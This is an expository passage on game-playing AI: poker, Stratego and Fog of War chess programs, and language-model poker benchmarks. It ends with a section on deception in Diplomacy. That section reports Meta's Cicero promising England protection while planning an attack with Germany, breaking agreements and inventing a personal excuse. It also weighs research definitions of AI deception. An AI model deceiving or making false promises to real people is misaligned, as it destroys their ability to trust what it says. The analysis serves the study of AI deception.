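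In the main test, one copy of Pluribus played five professionals at a time for 10,000 hands over 12 days. After a statistical correction for luck, it won an average of 48 thousandths of a big blind per hand, with a standard error of 25. The 95% interval runs from about −1 to 97. In a second test, two professionals each played 5,000 hands against five copies of the program. The copies won an average of 32 thousandths of a big blind per hand, with a standard error of 15.

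Both results support the same conclusion, but each is much less certain than the Libratus result. With six players, even an exact equilibrium strategy can lose money, so theory didn't guarantee that Pluribus would win. It still beat strong professionals after learning from its own games.

### Why the poker methods stalled at Stratego

Stratego has around 10^33 set-ups for each side, or about 10^66 for the two sides together, compared with 1.6 million pairs of poker hands. A program can't list them all, let alone store a strategy for each. Some versions of CFR replace the stored tables with neural networks, which estimate regrets for situations that the program has never seen. But some of these versions need to examine many alternative moves at each step, and others use statistical corrections that can become enormous in long games.

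The length of a Stratego game alone makes it hard for AI programs. A poker hand ends after a few rounds of betting, while a Stratego game usually takes hundreds of moves and can take 2,000. Every move gives a little information. A piece that moves can't be a Bomb or the Flag, and one that runs from an 8 is probably weaker. Poker programs could break a hand into manageable pieces, but nobody had found a good way to do that in Stratego. DeepMind (2022) reported that earlier Stratego programs had struggled to get beyond amateur level.

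DeepMind's DeepNash avoided the problem by not using search. It also has no belief model. Its network receives the board, the types each enemy piece could still be, and the last 40 moves, and returns a probability for each move. All its skill had to come from self-play, which in a game like this tends to cycle through the same strategies, as in the betting example.

DeepNash's training method, Regularised Nash Dynamics, counters the circling by penalising the program for departing from a reference policy. If *r* is the ordinary reward for an action *a*, the program trains on

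*r* − η log(π(*a*) / π_ref(*a*)) + η log(π′(*a*′) / π′_ref(*a*′))

where π is the player's policy, π_ref is the reference, the symbols with a prime are the opponent's, and η sets the strength of the penalty. With this change, learning settles at a fixed point. The program takes that point as its new reference and repeats the process, and in theory the sequence of fixed points converges to an equilibrium of the original game.

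The researchers demonstrate this with matching pennies, in which two players each choose heads or tails, and one wins if the choices match while the other wins if they differ. At equilibrium, both choose heads half the time. With η = 0.2 and a reference of 99.9% heads for both players, learning settles at 89.6% heads for the player who wants a match and 26.3% for the other. Solving the same equations with those figures as the new reference gives about 47% and 39%, much closer to equilibrium.

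In April 2022, DeepNash won 42 of 50 ranked games on Gravon, the largest online platform for Stratego. Its rating of 1,799 in that year's ranking put it third, behind players rated 1,868 and 1,831. It also won at least 97% of its games against each of eight existing programs, though it had not trained against any of them.

### Giving up pieces to keep secrets

In Stratego, higher-numbered pieces beat lower ones, and a battle reveals both pieces. A player who captures a piece therefore gives away information, a loss that the piece count doesn't show. In one game on Gravon, DeepNash could have taken the opponent's 6 with its 9, but its policy gave that move zero probability. The researchers think keeping the 9 hidden was probably worth more than capturing the 6. An opponent who knows where the 9 is can keep weaker pieces away from it and attack it with the 10.

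In another game, DeepNash had lost a 7 and an 8 and was behind in material. But its opponent had revealed the 10, the 9, an 8 and two 7s, while DeepNash had revealed none of its remaining pieces and had moved only two of them. The network's value for the position was 0.403 on a scale from −1 to 1, which corresponds to about a 70% chance of winning, and DeepNash won.

The value estimate is more informative than the win, since one game is weak evidence. DeepNash received no separate reward for concealing information during training, so the network must have learned how much concealment contributes to winning. A stronger test would compare such estimates with game results across many positions where one side is ahead in pieces and the other in information.

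DeepNash also produced billions of different set-ups. It usually hid the Flag on the back row behind Bombs but occasionally left it without them. Vincent de Boer, a three-time world champion who worked on the project, thinks these occasional exceptions are sound. An opponent who could rely on finding the Flag behind Bombs would have an easier endgame.

The researchers describe three bluffs from games against people. In the first, DeepNash chased the opponent's 8 with a Scout, which ranks only 2. Players normally chase an 8 only with a 9 or 10, so the opponent mistook the Scout for the 10 and led it to their Spy, the one movable piece that can capture a 10 by attacking it. When the Spy attacked, the Scout captured it.

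In the second bluff, DeepNash instead moved its hidden 10 in a way that made it look like a weaker piece, perhaps the Spy. The opponent lost an 8 by attacking it.

In the third, DeepNash moved a hidden Scout close to the opponent's 10, the way a player would move a Spy. A few moves later, DeepNash's 7 captured the opponent's 5, which could have taken the Scout and exposed the bluff.

All three actions worked because the opponent misjudged a piece, so they fit the definition of a bluff. But they are selected examples, and DeepMind didn't report how often DeepNash bluffed or how often its bluffs failed. The examples also don't show that DeepNash reasoned about its opponents' beliefs. As in the betting example, training could have made these moves more likely simply because they tended to win. The researchers say they use words like "deception" for convenience, to describe the play as a human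 observer might.

### Ataraxos

Ataraxos, the 2025 program by Samuel Sokota and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon, MIT and other universities, brought search back to Stratego. It first learned from 163 million games against itself. Straka and colleagues' Generals.io agent also learned by self-play. To keep Ataraxos from cycling through the same strategies, the researchers allowed large changes early in training and only small ones later.

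Slashdot's *AI Has Finally Learned To Play Stratego* (2026), which quotes a report from Ars Technica at length, describes Ataraxos's use of search ahead of each move as a bigger innovation than the changes to training. The belief model, which estimates the opponent's hidden pieces from how they have moved, made this workable by letting Ataraxos search a sample of plausible arrangements instead of the complete list of hidden states that the poker programs used.

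The training of the two Stratego programs differed greatly in cost.

| | DeepNash (2022) | Ataraxos (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Search before each move | No | Yes |
| Belief model | No | Yes |
| Training games | About 5.5 billion | 163 million |
| Hardware | 1,024 Google chips for two to three months | 16 graphics chips for a week, plus 4 for four days |
| Estimated cost | $3 million to $4.5 million | Under $10,000 |

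The number of games DeepNash played is inferred from the report that Ataraxos played about 34 times fewer. The Ataraxos team estimated DeepNash's cost using 2025 prices. *Superhuman AI for Stratego Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning and Test-Time Search* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) puts the cost of Ataraxos at "a few thousand dollars", while MIT News' *Games people — and machines — play* puts it at less than $10,000. Much of the saving came from a simulator that runs millions of moves per second on graphics chips.

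Ataraxos beat Pim Niemeijer by 15 wins to 1, with 4 draws. Niemeijer has won four world championships and spent more than 600 weeks as the top-ranked player, according to AtaraxosAI's *Ataraxos vs. Pim Niemeijer*, the developers' archive of the games. Max Roelofs, three times runner-up at the world championship, says in the archive that such a score is unusual because strong players have to take so many risks that matches between them are normally very close. De Boer considered the program's fixed strategy a large handicap.

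Ataraxos scored 85%, counting each draw as half a win. That score corresponds to a lead of about 300 Elo points. With only 20 games, a rough 95% interval runs from 170 to 620 points, so Ataraxos was clearly stronger, but by an uncertain margin. InternetUA's *ШІ Ataraxos переміг багаторазового чемпіона світу зі Stratego* (2026) reports that the program also won 38 of 40 games against people who challenged it at the 2025 world championship.

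No direct match between Ataraxos and DeepNash has been published, so they can only be compared through their results against humans. DeepNash scored 84% in ranked games against a variety of strong players and ended with a rating below two of them. Ataraxos scored a similar 85%, but against one man whom many consider the best player ever. Ataraxos is very probably the stronger program, but the size of the gap is unknown.

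It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from search. The programs differ in training method, simulator and networks as well, and comparing final results can't separate the effects of these differences. The fairest test would be to play Ataraxos at full strength against a copy with search switched off, as DeepMind did with AlphaGo Zero.

Gabriele Farina of MIT, a senior member of the Ataraxos team, told MIT News that machines are now "far better at bluffing than humans". In *This game-playing AI is the new champ at Stratego*, Zewe (2026) reports Sokota's explanation that bluffing is hard to calculate because each additional bluff makes the opponent expect more of them, which lowers the value of all of them. Bluffs lose value in the same way in the betting example, where the exact balance is known. The match results support Farina's claim only indirectly, because the 15–1 score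 measures overall play. Niemeijer might have lost because of the program's bluffs, its estimates of his pieces or its ordinary tactics.

### Obscuro and Fog of War chess

Fog of War chess has more hidden information than poker and less than Stratego. A program can usually keep a complete list of the positions that fit what it has seen, since there are often about a million, but it can't list everything the two players might think possible about each other.

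Poker programs reasoned about all the positions that the players couldn't jointly rule out. In Fog of War chess, there can be 10^18 such positions. Zhang and Sandholm show two that look unrelated, with different pieces moved on both sides, but are linked by nine levels of "I think that you think that…". Earlier methods would have had to work through that chain before searching from either position.

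A simpler approach is to assume that the opponent sees everything. This makes the search much easier but gives the program no reason to bluff, because such an opponent can't be fooled. Obscuro takes a middle course, dropping a position if it can infer that the opponent knows Obscuro has ruled it out. In theory this can discard something important, but the researchers report that it often works well in practice.

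For each move, Obscuro goes through the following steps.

1. It takes a random sample of up to a few hundred positions from its list and adds them to what remains of its previous calculations.
2. It computes an approximate equilibrium for this small game, using a fast variant of CFR.
3. It extends the lines of play that the equilibrium strategies make likely, while also trying some others. Stockfish estimates the value of each new position as if both sides could see the whole board.
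4. It repeats the second and third steps until its time runs out, then chooses a move from the resulting strategy.

Zhang and Sandholm published Obscuro at ICLR 2026, a leading machine-learning conference. It scored 85.1% in 1,000 games against the previous best program. Against people rated between 1,450 and 2,006 on Chess.com, it won 97 of 100 games, not counting 17 that the researchers excluded for reasons such as lost connections or opponents losing on purpose. It beat the top-ranked player, rated 2,318, by 16–4 over two days, which gave him a night to study the first ten games. If the two were equally strong, a result at least this lopsided, in either direction, would occur only about 1.2% of the time.

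Zhang and Sandholm also switched off parts of the program and had the full version play against each reduced one.

| Change to the opponent | Score of the full program |
|---|---|
| Simple hand-written evaluation instead of Stockfish's | 81.9% |
| No limit on randomising among moves | 70.2% |
| Strategies for certain other situations kept from the previous move | 58.0% |
| Both sides explore unusual moves during the search, instead of one | 53.3% |

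The third row helps explain why hidden information is hard. Obscuro plays better when it also recalculates what it would do in situations that it knows it isn't in, but that the opponent may still consider possible.

More surprisingly, Obscuro plays better when it chooses among at most three moves, although in theory a player needs to mix moves to stay unpredictable. It mixes at all only when it evaluates its strategy as safe. DeepNash also discards moves that it gives a very low probability. One explanation is that an approximate strategy gives some small probabilities to moves that are mistakes, and removing them does more good than harm. But the reduced version of Obscuro did not search for patterns to exploit, so the experiment doesn't show how much safety the program gave up.

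More search time also helps, though with diminishing returns. Doubling it from a sixteenth to an eighth of a second per move gave the slower version a score of 56.4% against the faster one, while doubling it from 8 to 16 seconds gave 52.3%. If the gains from all eight doublings add up, they total about 240 Elo points, roughly the lead that Obscuro, running on an ordinary computer, has over the top-ranked human.

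Two features of Obscuro's design limit it to games like Fog of War chess. It relies on Stockfish's evaluation, which is useful because the game resembles ordinary chess, and it keeps a complete list of possible positions, which is practical only while they number in the millions. Obscuro also samples from that list without considering which positions the opponent is likely to have chosen. Zhang and Sandholm suggest sampling with a model of the opponent's behaviour instead, which is close to what Ataraxos's belief model does in Stratego.

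## Taking risks

Risk-taking means accepting a wider spread of outcomes in return for a better chance at the goal. Every bluff in poker or Stratego is a risk, since the opponent may see through it. A player who is wrong about the odds makes an error, and one who accepts a wider spread without improving the chance of reaching the goal is reckless. A large losing bet can look the same in all three cases. To tell them apart, an observer has to know what the player was trying to achieve and what it believed about the odds.

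### How the reward sets the attitude to risk

Suppose a Go program can choose between a line of play that wins by half a point 90% of the time and one that wins by twenty points 80% of the time. If a win counts +1 and a loss −1, the first line is worth 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 and the second 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, so the program chooses the first. If the reward were the margin instead, and every loss were by ten points, the first line would be worth −0.55 points and the second 14, so the program would choose the second.

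A program that cares only about winning should also gamble when it is behind. If the final margin is normally distributed with mean *m* and standard deviation σ, the chance of winning is Φ(*m*/σ), where Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution.

| Expected margin | σ = 5 | σ = 10 | σ = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead by 5 points | 84% | 69% | 60% |
| Behind by 5 points | 16% | 31% | 40% |

A player who is behind benefits from complicating the game, even if this makes a heavy defeat more likely, while the leader benefits from keeping it simple. In Civilization, a language model destroyed Toulouse with nuclear weapons while trying to stop a rival's victory. A losing player has no reason to avoid that kind of escalation in a game where all defeats count the same.

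AlphaGo's reward counted only wins and losses, and its play when ahead is consistent with that. It won its first game against Ke Jie by half a point, the smallest possible margin. It often gave up points late in games it was winning, so a narrow score was poor evidence that the game had been close.

AlphaGo gambled badly when it was behind. After Lee Sedol's unexpected move in their fourth game, it played several moves that could work only if Lee overlooked an obvious reply. The reward explains why AlphaGo would risk losing more points, but not why it chose such poor gambles. It probably chose them because its search assumed an opponent who played much like itself. Against such an opponent, nearly every move in a lost position looks equally hopeless, so the program had little basis for choosing the move a tired human would find hardest to answer.

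OpenAI Five earned rewards for gold and kills as well as victory, and later rewards counted for less. That favours taking a small advantage now over waiting for a larger one. The program attacked early, and it often spent gold early in the game to revive a dead hero at once. Human teams usually save that option for a decisive fight later. Reviving a hero early makes sense if the hero gets back in time to help win the next fight, and OpenAI Five was unusually good at bringing its heroes together. A human team that copied the habit without that skill might waste the gold.

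Poker programs are usually designed to win the most chips on average, regardless of how much their results vary. Libratus surprised professionals with bets several times the size of the pot. The earlier betting example, with a pot of 100 and equally common winning and losing hands, shows why such large bets are attractive. The table assumes that both players bluff and call at the equilibrium rates.

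| Bet | Average result | Standard deviation | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 75 | 97 | 100 |
| 200 | 83 | 134 | 200 |
| 1,000 | 95 | 310 | 1,000 |

Raising the bet from 100 to 1,000 adds 20 chips to the average and more than triples the standard deviation. A program designed only to maximize its average chips should make the larger bet, while a professional with a limited bankroll might reasonably refuse to. In most real hands the bettor can't be certain of winning, so the largest bet is not always the best one. Bets larger than the pot have since become a normal part of professional play, though not only because of Libratus, since players were also studying with commercial programs that recommend such bets.

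### Language models at the poker table

How much risk a language model takes depends partly on its instructions. Google added poker to Game Arena in February 2026 as a test of what Kelly calls "calculated risk". The models play two-player no-limit hold'em, and their stacks reset to 100 big blinds before every hand. The prompt includes an instruction to maximise expected value. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues explain that without it, a model might reasonably play cautiously to protect its bankroll, or try to be entertaining.

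Vals AI's *Poker Agent* (2025) creates different incentives. Ten models play 100 hands at one table, chips carry over from hand to hand, and a model that loses all its chips is out. Ratings depend on chip counts and the order of elimination. A model in second place may therefore be right to decline a bet that would win chips on average, which would be a mistake in Game Arena.

*GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026) measures models against a fixed standard by having each one play 5,000 hands against a specialised game system that approximates equilibrium play. Every model lost. The table gives results in big blinds per 100 hands, adjusted for luck.

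| Player | Result |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.3, highest reasoning setting | −16 |
| GPT-5.4, highest reasoning setting | −18 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −20 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −31 |
| Grok 4 | −60 |
| Program that always folds if it can | −65 |
| GPT-4 | −136 |
| Program that always goes all-in | −381 |

The last of these programs is about as reckless as a poker player can be, and GPT-4 did worse than a player that never risked a chip voluntarily. Newer models play much better. The equilibrium program had earlier beaten Slumbot, the 2018 computer poker champion, by 19 big blinds per 100 hands, so the best models are roughly level with Slumbot on this measure. The comparison with people is less exact, because strong professionals win about 5 big blinds per 100 hands but presumably against much weaker opposition.

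Some of the losses came from misreading cards rather than from risk. GPT-5.3 misread its own cards in about 2% of hands, usually by treating two cards of different suits as if they matched. Claude Opus 4.6 once described its hand as "complete air" while holding three fours.

GPT-5.3 was also too cautious when the opponent opened with a raise, which is a common situation. It reraised only with its very best hands and called with almost everything else, so an attentive opponent could fold whenever it reraised. The equilibrium program doesn't adjust to its opponents, so the benchmark leaves out most of what GPT-5.3 would lose through this habit.

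Other models have both underestimated and overestimated a hand's chances. GPT-4o rated a king and a ten of different suits as weak and preferred to fold them, according to *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?* (2026). In *ChatGPT is shockingly bad at poker*, the statistician and poker player Nate Silver describes the opposite mistake. ChatGPT simulated a game in which a player with an ace and a two of different suits, who had already put in $25, called $625 more against three opponents who had all shown strength. ChatGPT explained that she liked the odds, but Silver calls them terrible.

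Poker results rarely show what a model believed when it bet. *Confident at the moment of action* (Joshi, 2026) recorded this directly in a chess variant where players can secretly transfer royal status from the king to another piece. A player wins by capturing the opponent's royal piece. On every turn, the model chose a move and gave the probability that each of the most likely enemy pieces was royal. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite captured 62 pieces that it had given at least a 50% chance of being royal. If those probabilities had been accurate, at least 31 of the pieces should have been royal, but only one was.

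The test is somewhat harsh, because a piece left open to capture is less likely to be the royal one. But a player who understood the game would allow for that. These captures look like bold gambles, but they are errors given the model's stated beliefs. The model could still win games while making them, so its win rate alone would not have revealed the problem.

If models misjudge how much a hand is worth, external limits on their betting should help. *PokerSkill* (Li, Wang and Huang, 2026) gave models rules written by experienced players. The rules set one budget for betting and another for calling for each type of hand. A medium-strength hand might justify one bet but not three, and larger bets use up more of the budget. The model chooses among the actions the rules still allow.

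Against the same equilibrium program, GPT-5.5 lost 13.2 big blinds per 100 hands with an ordinary prompt and 5.7 with the rules. Always taking the first action the rules permitted also lost 13.2, so the model's judgment helped once the rules had narrowed its choices. The rules also supply a correct description of the cards, and Li and colleagues did not measure how much of the gain came from that description rather than from the betting limits.

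A model can bet heavily and still play well. In the Vals tournament, DeepSeek V3.2 played relatively few hands but bet heavily on them, and it did well. Gemini 3 Flash finished third with a much more cautious style, and GPT-5.2 came first while playing many hands with steady aggression. Llama 4 Maverick did badly. It entered many pots, seldom bet, and often folded after putting chips in, a pattern that no attitude to risk justifies.

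In *Husky Hold'em Benchmark*, Kumar, Nguyen and colleagues had language models write programs to play poker instead of playing it themselves. The best programs tended to be balanced or aggressive, and the lower-ranked ones more defensive.

### How many hands a result needs

A typical standard deviation in no-limit hold'em is about 100 big blinds per 100 hands. Over *n* hands, the standard error of a player's average result is then 100/√(*n*/100). To distinguish an edge of *e* from zero with 95% confidence, *e* has to be at least 1.96 standard errors, which gives

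*n* = 100 × (1.96 × 100 / *e*)²

For an edge of 5 big blinds per 100 hands, which is a good professional's win rate, *n* is about 154,000 hands. An edge of 50 needs only about 1,500, so a short tournament can identify a terrible player but can't rank good ones.

Researchers need fewer hands if they remove some of the luck. Game Arena plays each series of deals twice with the seats swapped, much as in the Libratus match. Provost and colleagues use AIVAT, a method that subtracts an estimate of how much lucky cards and random choices of action contributed to each result, without favouring either player. It cuts the standard deviation to about a third, and therefore the number of hands needed to about a tenth.

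Most of the tournaments have been too short to distinguish models of similar skill. In the 2025 PokerBattle, nine models played at four tables for five days with $10 and $20 blinds. Each played 3,799 hands, according to tbreak's *OpenAI o3 wins AI poker tournament*, or "nearly 4,000" in Rocking Robots' *LLMs sit down at the poker table and show their limits*. *LLM Poker Arena* (Ohanian, 2026) ran 1,000-hand matches between every pair of six models. The table shows the smallest edge over the field that each test could detect, assuming the same standard deviation throughout.

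| Test | Hands per model | Smallest detectable edge, in big blinds per 100 hands |
|---|---|---|
| PokerBattle | 3,799 | 32 |
| Ohanian | 5,000 | 28 |
| Vals AI | 5,000 to 10,000 | 20 to 28 |
| Provost and colleagues, without adjustment | 5,000 | 28 |
| Provost and colleagues, adjusted for luck | 5,000 | 9 |
| Game Arena, one pair of models | 20,000 | 14 |
| Game Arena, all opponents together | 180,000 | 4.6 |

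TechRadar's *OpenAI beats Google, Meta, and Grok in all-AI poker tournament* reports that OpenAI's o3 won PokerBattle with a profit of $36,691. That is about 48 big blinds per 100 hands, which suggests that o3 was better than the average player at those tables. The order of the other models is less reliable, because a gap between two models means little unless it is at least about 45 big blinds per 100 hands.

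The Vals organisers saw the same problem in their own games. A model that finished first in one seating went out early in another, and models dealt the same pair of aces in the same seat got results ranging from a loss of 72 chips to a gain of 467. The organisers repeated shuffles with different seatings, which removes some of the luck, but the difference between first and third place is still weak evidence about which attitude to risk works best.

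Luck can even reverse the sign of a result. GPT-5.4 won 29 big blinds per 100 hands over its 5,000 hands against the equilibrium program, but adjusting for luck turned this into a loss of 18. Claude Opus 4.6 went from a gain of 21 to a loss of 20. Corrections that large should be rare if the standard deviation is 100. Results probably vary more than that in two-player games with deep stacks, and if so, the table overstates the reliability of tests that don't adjust for luck.

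Ohanian's figures also suggest some very wild play. GPT-5.2 won 143 big blinds per 100 hands, and the models had to buy new chips 368 times in 15 matches. DeepSeek's model won the most hands but had the worst overall result, which can happen when a player wins many small pots and loses a few enormous ones.

Even after adjusting for luck, some results remain uncertain. In Li and colleagues' experiment, the expert rules cut Claude Opus 4.7's loss from 17.0 to 8.7 big blinds per 100 hands, but the standard error of that difference is about 7, so the improvement could easily be due to chance. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 showed clearer gains.

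Game Arena's poker benchmark is the only one of these tests large enough to detect a professional's edge, and only when a model's results against all nine opponents are combined. Its mirrored deals should make it somewhat more precise than the table shows.

### Bidding and bluffing in Cattle Trade

Unlike poker players, who risk chips to win chips, players of the card game Kuhhandel risk money to collect sets of four animals. The value of a set depends on what else the player owns. *Cattle Trade* (Müller and Müller, 2026) turns the game into a benchmark and reports 242 four-player games with seven of the cheaper language models and three simple hand-written programs.

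Players buy animals at auction or challenge an opponent who owns the same kind of animal. The challenger puts money cards face down, some of which may be worth zero. The opponent can take the money unseen and give up the animal, or make a hidden counter-offer, in which case the higher offer wins. The challenger can bluff by offering only zeros, and gets the animal for nothing if the opponent accepts.

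The final score is the total value of a player's complete sets multiplied by the number of sets. Three sets with a total value of 1,250 score 3,750, while two sets with a total of 1,800 score 3,600. Paying far more than an animal's face value can therefore be a good risk late in the game. Gemini 3 Flash did this in one game to complete its fourth set and gained about 1,800 points overall.

Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite also paid high prices but scored few points in return. Its average bid was 2.5 times the value of the whole set, and it bid just as high early in the game as late. Gemini 3 Flash started at about a quarter of the set's value and reached 2.5 times only near the end. Gemini 3 Flash typically scored 1.77 points per coin spent, compared with 0.23 for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite also bid more money than it had in 1.2% of auctions, the highest rate of any player, and once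 opened a challenge when it had no money cards.

How often a player bluffed did not separate good players from bad ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite finished last, and 26% of its offers consisted entirely of zeros. The figure was 27% for TrackerAgent, a hand-written program that keeps count of its opponents' cards and money, which ranked above six of the seven language models. Gemini 3 Flash ranked first and bluffed in only 9% of its offers.

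Gemini 3 Flash made some of its zero offers against opponents who had run out of money. This carries almost no risk under the rules, because an opponent without money can only match the zero, the players then repeat the challenge, and the challenger wins after three ties. Such an offer requires only an accurate count of the opponent's money, although it looks like a daring bluff in the statistics.

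DeepSeek V3.2 raised its own bid from 10 to 850 over 49 rounds while nobody else was bidding. It may have treated its own bid as a rival's by mistake, but raising an unchallenged bid isn't enough to prove that. An auction ends only when all bidders pass in the same round, and each of the three hand-written programs also made more than half of its bids when no rival had bid since its own previous bid.

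Luck also affects these results. Gemini 3 Flash's scores ranged from 0 to more than 10,000, and most models played about 50 of the games used for the main ranking. Gemini 3 Flash won 73% of its games in that ranking and TrackerAgent won 54%, but the ranges for their estimated skill overlap. Müller and Müller also set the models to low reasoning effort and tested no human players, so stronger models might avoid the overbidding, and human beginners might overbid too.

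## Deceiving through conversation: Diplomacy, Werewolf and Blood on the Clocktower

A poker bluff ends within seconds, when the opponent folds or calls. In games with conversation, a player may have to defend the same lie for hours, sometimes against several others who compare what they have heard.

Deceiving people means causing them to believe something false, and players can do it in several ways. They can withhold information another player would want. They can bluff by action, as DeepNash did when it moved a weak Stratego piece as if it were strong. They can lie, which means saying something they believe is false. The most demanding way is to keep up a false story, because everything they later say and do has to fit the original lie, and a slip in front of one listener can ruin it.

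In the board game Diplomacy, seven players control European powers just before the First World War and compete for 34 supply centres. On each turn they negotiate privately in pairs, then all reveal their orders at once. A unit can support another player's unit, so players need allies, but no agreement is binding.

*AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023) describes an exchange involving Cicero, a Diplomacy program Meta announced in 2022. Cicero, playing France, agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea. It then told England it would defend England if anyone invaded there. Once England believed this, Cicero told Germany they were ready to attack.

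Cicero did not tell England about its agreement with Germany. Its promise to England was a lie if Cicero already planned to break it. Cicero also kept up a false story, which was easy because only England had to believe it and Germany had no reason to reveal the truth. The exchange contains no bluff by action, which would have required a move on the board, such as placing a fleet where it seemed to guard England.

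### Intention or pattern

Whether the promise was a lie depends on what Cicero planned when it sent the message, and some people doubt that a program can intend to deceive. Lying is traditionally defined as saying something you believe is false and intending the listener to accept it as true. Park and colleagues instead define a system as deceptive if it systematically causes false beliefs as a way of achieving something other than telling the truth. It is hard to tell whether a program has beliefs or intentions, but observers can check whether its statements keep misleading people in ways that help it.

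Park and colleagues also argue that some programs may have intentions in the ordinary sense. According to functionalism, a widely held view in philosophy, a state is a belief or a desire because of the role it plays in producing behaviour. If the best explanation of a program's messages is that it wants to win and expects a lie to help, that is some reason to think it has that desire and that belief. Other philosophers also require internal representations of the right kind. Some critics hold that language models only role-play or predict the next word. Park and colleagues reply that one can still ask whether the role-play and predictions mislead people.

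The two definitions disagree about some cases. A player who sincerely promises peace every spring and finds a good reason to attack every autumn is deceptive under the pattern definition but not under the one that requires intent. The pattern definition also fits poker poorly. Park and colleagues count the bluffs of the poker program Pluribus as deception, yet an opponent who knows that a third of a program's bets are bluffs has no false beliefs about them and just can't tell which ones to call.

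A neighbour deciding whether to trust a player needs to know how the player has tended to behave. Intention matters more for predicting what the player will do in a new situation, because a player who plans to deceive will look for new ways to do it when the old ones stop working. A player who merely changes plans a lot has no reason to do so.

### How Cicero chose its words

Cicero had a planner that chose moves and a language model that wrote messages to fit them. In *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues describe a cycle that Cicero repeated during each negotiation.

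1. An imitation model, trained on human games, predicted what each player would do, given the board and the conversation so far.
2. The planner shifted these predictions towards moves that would benefit each player, then chose Cicero's best response.
3. The planner gave the language model an "intent", which consisted of Cicero's planned moves and the moves it wanted from the recipient.
4. The language model wrote a message to match.
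5. Filters discarded messages that were nonsensical, contradicted the intent or would make Cicero's plan less successful.

The language model learned from nearly 13 million messages in about 40,000 human games. To teach it to write messages that matched a plan, the researchers had to label each human message with the moves it announced. Human players often lie, so the moves they actually made would have been misleading labels. The researchers instead generated the labels with a model that predicted moves from conversation and was trained only on cases where players seemed to be telling the truth.

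Cicero had no separate test for whether other players were lying. It weighed what their words suggested against what would benefit them. In simplified form, the planner gave a move *a* a probability proportional to

τ(*a*) · exp(*Q*(*a*) / λ)

where τ(*a*) is the imitation model's probability, *Q*(*a*) is the value of the move to the player making it, and λ sets how much weight the imitation model gets. Suppose an ally has promised support, the imitation model gives a 90% chance that the ally will keep the promise, and breaking it would be worth 0.05 more to the ally.

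| λ | Predicted chance that the ally breaks the promise |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 11% |
| 0.05 | 23% |
| 0.01 | 94% |

When Cicero chose its own move, it maximised *u*(*a*) + λ log τ(*a*), where *u*(*a*) is the move's value to Cicero, τ(*a*) is the move's probability given the conversation, and λ was only 0.003. If a promised move had a probability of 90% and a betrayal 1%, the second term favoured the promised move by 0.003 × ln 90, or about 0.014. Cicero would break the promise for any larger gain in value, so even a small gain was enough, about 1.4 percentage points if the values are shares of the final score.

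Cicero played 40 games in an anonymous online league between August and October 2022, with five minutes for each negotiation. Its average score was 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its 82 opponents. It ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game, and second among the 19 who had played at least five. Its opponents had not been told they were facing a program in those games, and none of their messages during play suggested they suspected it.

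### Was Cicero honest?

Bakhtin and colleagues wrote that Cicero was "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". By design, its messages reflected the moves it planned for the current turn. Such messages could reveal an attack to its victim, so one filter removed those that would harm Cicero's prospects. The designers therefore tried to build a player that withheld information but did not lie.

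Park and colleagues reject the claim of honesty. They argue that a commitment is honest only if the player means it when making it and then keeps it. Besides the North Sea exchange, they describe a game in which Cicero agreed with England to keep an area free of troops, then quickly proposed to Germany that the two of them attack England. In another game, Cicero attacked Russia despite a non-aggression agreement. When the player asked why, Cicero replied that it had expected Russia to betray it.

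Cicero's designers attribute its broken agreements to replanning. Cicero recalculated its plan after every message it sent or received and played the latest version, so a promise could match its plan at the time but not its eventual move. This is a reasonable defence against the charge of lying, but not against that of unreliability, because Cicero didn't necessarily tell an ally that its plan had changed.

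A change of plan can't easily explain the North Sea exchange, since Cicero had agreed to the attack before it reassured England. But the planner controlled only what Cicero said about the current turn. For later turns, Cicero used intents from a model that imitated people. If the promise to England concerned a later turn, it may not have reflected any plan. Cicero would then not have planned the betrayal in advance, but the promise would still hardly be honest. Cicero's internal records might settle the question by showing what it intended when it sent each message.

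Cicero also made false statements unrelated to moves. After a ten-minute outage, a player asked where it had been, and it replied that it was on the phone with its girlfriend. Park and colleagues attribute this to the goal of winning by building trust. But Cicero's planner considered only the current turn's moves and did not model how a conversation would affect a relationship later. The language model probably just produced the kind of excuse a human player would give.

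### Tactics more than talk

Cicero's results don't show whether it won by talking well or by moving well. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu et al., 2024) first tested this with 180 games in which copies of Cicero played each other. In each game, three copies could talk and four could not. The talking copies used ordinary language, messages about moves only, or random messages from old games.

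The content of the messages made little difference. The best kind of message gained players 0.2 more supply centres than random messages did (95% interval −0.5 to 0.9), while playing France instead of Russia gained them 2.8. Copies of Cicero may be unusually hard to influence, so this result doesn't show that talk is useless against people.

The researchers then organised 24 games with two to four human players each and Cicero in the remaining seats. Cicero won 20 of them. Before each negotiation, the researchers recorded every player's planned moves. They counted an attempt at persuasion as successful if the recipient made a suggested move that hadn't been in their plan. They counted a commitment as broken if a player announced a move and then didn't make it.

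| Sender and recipient | Messages with a broken commitment | Successful attempts at persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| Human to human | 1.5% | 21.1% |
| Human to Cicero | 1.2% | 8.6% |
| Cicero to human | 0.8% | 10.9% |
| Cicero to Cicero | 0.6% | 7.0% |

People were about twice as successful as Cicero at persuading other people. Suspicion may explain part of the gap, because these players knew that programs were taking part and could usually identify them by the end of a game. The figures for broken commitments are rough, since only about half of the cases the software flagged were real, but they suggest Cicero was at least as reliable as the people it played. The claim that it was largely honest is therefore fair by Diplomacy's low standards.

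The human players nevertheless suspected 14.4% of Cicero's messages of being lies, compared with 7.1% of messages from people. They were also more willing to lie to Cicero, marking 273 of their messages to it as lies (about 5%), compared with 45 of their messages to other people (about 2%).

The recipients were poor at detecting lies. They spotted five of those 45 lies. If they had suspected the same share of messages at random, they would have caught about three.

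### Language models at Diplomacy

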